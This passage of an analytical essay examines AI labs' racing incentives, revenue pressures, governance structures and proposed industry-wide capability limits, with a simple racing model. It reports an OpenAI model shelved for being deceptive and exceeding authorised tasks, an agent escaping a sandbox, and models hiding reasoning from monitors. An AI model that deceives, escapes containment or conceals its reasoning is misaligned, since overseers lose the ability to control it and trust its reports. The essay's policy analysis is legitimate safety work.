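Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, who wins the race depends mostly on capability, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

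In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d ÷ µ, and taking a success away from a rival is worth e × s. But its own victory becomes riskier by d, which matters in the 1 ÷ n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

(d ÷ µ) × e × s = d ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

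If this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, and e and µ both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, keeping µ at 1.

| | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
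| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between teams both raise the risk. Less obviously, so does teams' knowledge of one another's capabilities. With that knowledge, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it takes fewer when a rival is close behind.

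Revenue doesn't appear in the model, but it can affect e, the enmity between competitors. Enmity needn't involve hatred, since a rival's success may ruin a company that falls behind and can't pay for the compute it has ordered.

The percentages are only illustrations, and they probably overstate the danger on a gradual path. The model assumes a single race, whereas companies that sell a series of products compete repeatedly, and losing once may cost only a few months' sales. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but training an AI system to follow instructions reliably is a precaution that makes the system easier to sell.

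### How revenue could make AI safer

Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need the strongest models, because some failures don't appear in weaker ones, and that a company at the frontier can influence its rivals and governments. Building such models costs far more than donors are likely to give. This argument has some merit. METR could study how AI was speeding up research at a leading laboratory only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. The same figures from a laboratory far behind the frontier would be much less informative about the most dangerous systems.

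Revenue can make a company less dependent on investors. Customers cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs, but OpenAI still relies on investors to cover about half of its costs. Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that a public share sale would probably value OpenAI well below its last private target. A company in that position has to consider how every delay will look to investors whose money it will soon need. Anthropic can disappoint investors for a quarter or two without running short of money.

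But customers can also exert pressure. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud platforms owned by its competitors.

Customers punish unsafe systems mainly when the failures hurt the customers themselves. A business will soon stop paying for an agent that deletes its files, but it has less reason to object if the same model helps a stranger attack somebody else. Anthropic estimates, as Nolan also reports, that customers who turned out to be breaking its usage policies supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue this year, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Many of the violations may have been harmless, and Anthropic did at least look for them, but a company that enforces its rules strictly gives up substantial revenue. Character.AI's young users showed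 that people can also be very attached to a product that is dangerous for them.

### Decisions in which commerce seems to have won

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20%.

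Leike's statement is strong evidence that safety research lost out in the competition for compute at OpenAI, because he was in a good position to know whether his team had enough chips. It is weaker evidence that revenue was the cause, because research into new capabilities needed the same chips, and most of OpenAI's research money came from investors. Leike then joined Anthropic, which also sells AI, so he evidently didn't think that selling products always ruins safety work.

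Anthropic's change of policy is a clearer example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a version that separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

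Anthropic, itself one of the competing companies, gave almost exactly the reasoning in the racing model. It did add some measures in return, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies. But it now promises to stop only if rivals are not close behind, which excludes the case where such a promise matters most.

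OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Neither revision proves that sales were the motive. A government laboratory with no customers might also refuse to stop while a rival country continued, and Safe Superintelligence could face the same pressure without having sold anything. A company with revenue has more to lose by falling behind, but the wish to be first, or to keep someone worse from being first, can be enough to keep a developer from stopping.

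### Decisions in which it did not

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

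OpenAI made another costly decision that month when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Sam Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, had to determine the company's speed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

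OpenAI shelved the model even though it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and wanted new capital, so a company that badly needs money can still give up a planned release. Not having the model to sell may help explain why OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November, although it had also cut its prices.

It's harder to say how much of a sacrifice this was. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and businesses might have rejected it. The gap was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision would be stronger evidence if the model had been dangerous only to outsiders, or if fixing it had taken a year.

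In early 2026, Anthropic gave up business on principle by refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in late February, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* recounts. This happened within days of the change to Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic was willing to lose a powerful customer but not to promise that it would stop training unilaterally. The lost revenue was a known amount that its fast-growing sales elsewhere could cover, but stopping could have made it fall behind the frontier.

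A handful of cases can't show how often companies put revenue ahead of safety. Outsiders hear about a resignation or a cancelled launch, but seldom about a test that a team shortened by a week to meet a deadline. The cases do suggest that companies find it easier to delay one model than to accept a rule that might stop them indefinitely.

### Legal limits on investors' power

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to put shareholders' financial interests first. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

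This status gives directors a good defence if shareholders sue them for delaying a profitable model, but it doesn't oblige them to delay. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who thinks a release is reckless can't sue to enforce the company's mission. Even when shareholders do sue, courts usually accept any reasonable decision that directors make without a conflict of interest.

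Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and designed it to choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders will still largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust takes control once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

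Outside investors therefore have little power to force Anthropic to release a model. The arrangement depends mostly on the judgement of its seven founders, who do have that power. They own a lot of stock themselves, and a special share class doesn't reduce the company's expenses.

OpenAI's structure looks stronger on paper. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. OpenAI's commitments to the attorney general of Delaware require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the two.

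However, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same board members when the structure began. The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company, so its money for charity depended on the company's success.

OpenAI's earlier structure failed its one major test in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, and the directors explained their decision badly. But it showed that the legal right to remove a chief executive is of limited use if the staff and the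 main supplier of compute can take the business elsewhere.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The list of risks runs to about 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600 when it went public as Facebook, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length alone means little, because the list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

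Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim they weren't told about a risk. The warnings may also make it easier to put the mission first, because someone who bought shares after reading that Anthropic would balance profit against humanity's benefit has a weak case against the company when it does so.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic doesn't fully maximise profits, but that in the prospectus it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

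Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the first day of trading. He said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and under human control, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He told CNBC that this was like having a car that could do 200 miles an hour and driving it at 90 while working out how to go faster safely. He didn't say what would count as sufficient confidence, which makes it harder to hold him to this.

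Investors will probably test the promise when a rival releases something better. SAN suggests that analysts could then call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision. Its employees may instead push for caution. Many joined because of its safety mission, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that some could leave if they think it has abandoned its values. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Because talented researchers are scarce, the threat of losing them may restrain the company more than the wording of its charter does.

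### A joint limit on capability

Amodei replied to Coxon with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI was asking for a similar slowdown. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeals six days after it launched GPT-6 Astra. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes this kind of "pacing" from a pause, because developers would continue at a speed that depended on how well safeguards and institutions were keeping up. Leicht also complains that no one knows what this means in practice.

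*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made in late November. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss after the text prediction stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

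Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. They did not propose a first limit, or say who would check compliance or what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

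The racing model explains why a joint limit could work where individual promises fail. When five teams that don't know their capabilities race, with e and µ both equal to 1, each has only a 4% chance of building the first AI and having it work safely. If all five agree to take every precaution, none falls behind, each team's chance rises to 20%, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to zero.

But if one team cheats while the others keep their word, it can raise its chance of success from 20% to about 36% by cutting its safety level to 0.6. The risk of disaster then rises from zero to about 24%. Teams that expect cheating will cheat too, so the agreement needs a way to detect it. The evaluators whom Anthropic plans to let into its offices could help with this. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products can also break antitrust law, so the companies may need a government's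 approval.

Pachocki has published OpenAI's perplexity scores. He acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the racing model, this kind of openness reduces safety unless an agreement follows, because teams take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are.

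On 4 December Kaplan published the equivalent figures for Anthropic and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he objects to basing a limit on loss. He thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

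OpenAI's first reasoning model supports Kaplan's first objection, since it was much more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. A company that had reached its limit on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and measuring loss wouldn't detect the improvement. The limit would also shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which can give models more control over what they reveal in their written reasoning. Kaplan's objections don't look self-serving, since much of Anthropic's recent progress came after the prediction stage of training, and a limit on loss might hardly restrict the company.

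A limit on loss has some advantages over a limit on training compute. Loss falls when methods improve, whereas a compute limit would miss the kind of progress that let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models on fairly modest budgets. OpenAI wants the first limit to address the danger of losing the ability to monitor models, and loss suits that purpose because models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A combination of loss, test results and the amount of reinforcement learning would be harder to game than any one of them.

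A limit would not cancel the companies' contracts for compute. Consider a company in roughly Anthropic's position, with $68 billion in annual revenue, a $70 billion compute bill for the coming year and $20 billion in other costs. If better models doubled its revenue, it would have $46 billion left over. If a limit kept revenue where it was, it would be $22 billion short. Anthropic has enough reserves to survive several years like that, but OpenAI doesn't.

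Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research and some kinds of product work. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, so that companies couldn't avoid the restriction by relabeling it. Under a rule like this, a company could still earn some revenue from its chips by moving them from capability research to serving customers.

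If every laboratory did this at once, though, the supply of AI services would rise and prices would probably fall. Developers of open-weight models are only a few months behind and would catch up unless the limit applied to them too, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the best model. A company that had ordered a lot of compute expecting rapid growth would then have the strongest reason to argue that its safeguards were ready for the next limit. Companies would find it easier to keep to a limit if they agreed on it before signing many more contracts they can't cancel.
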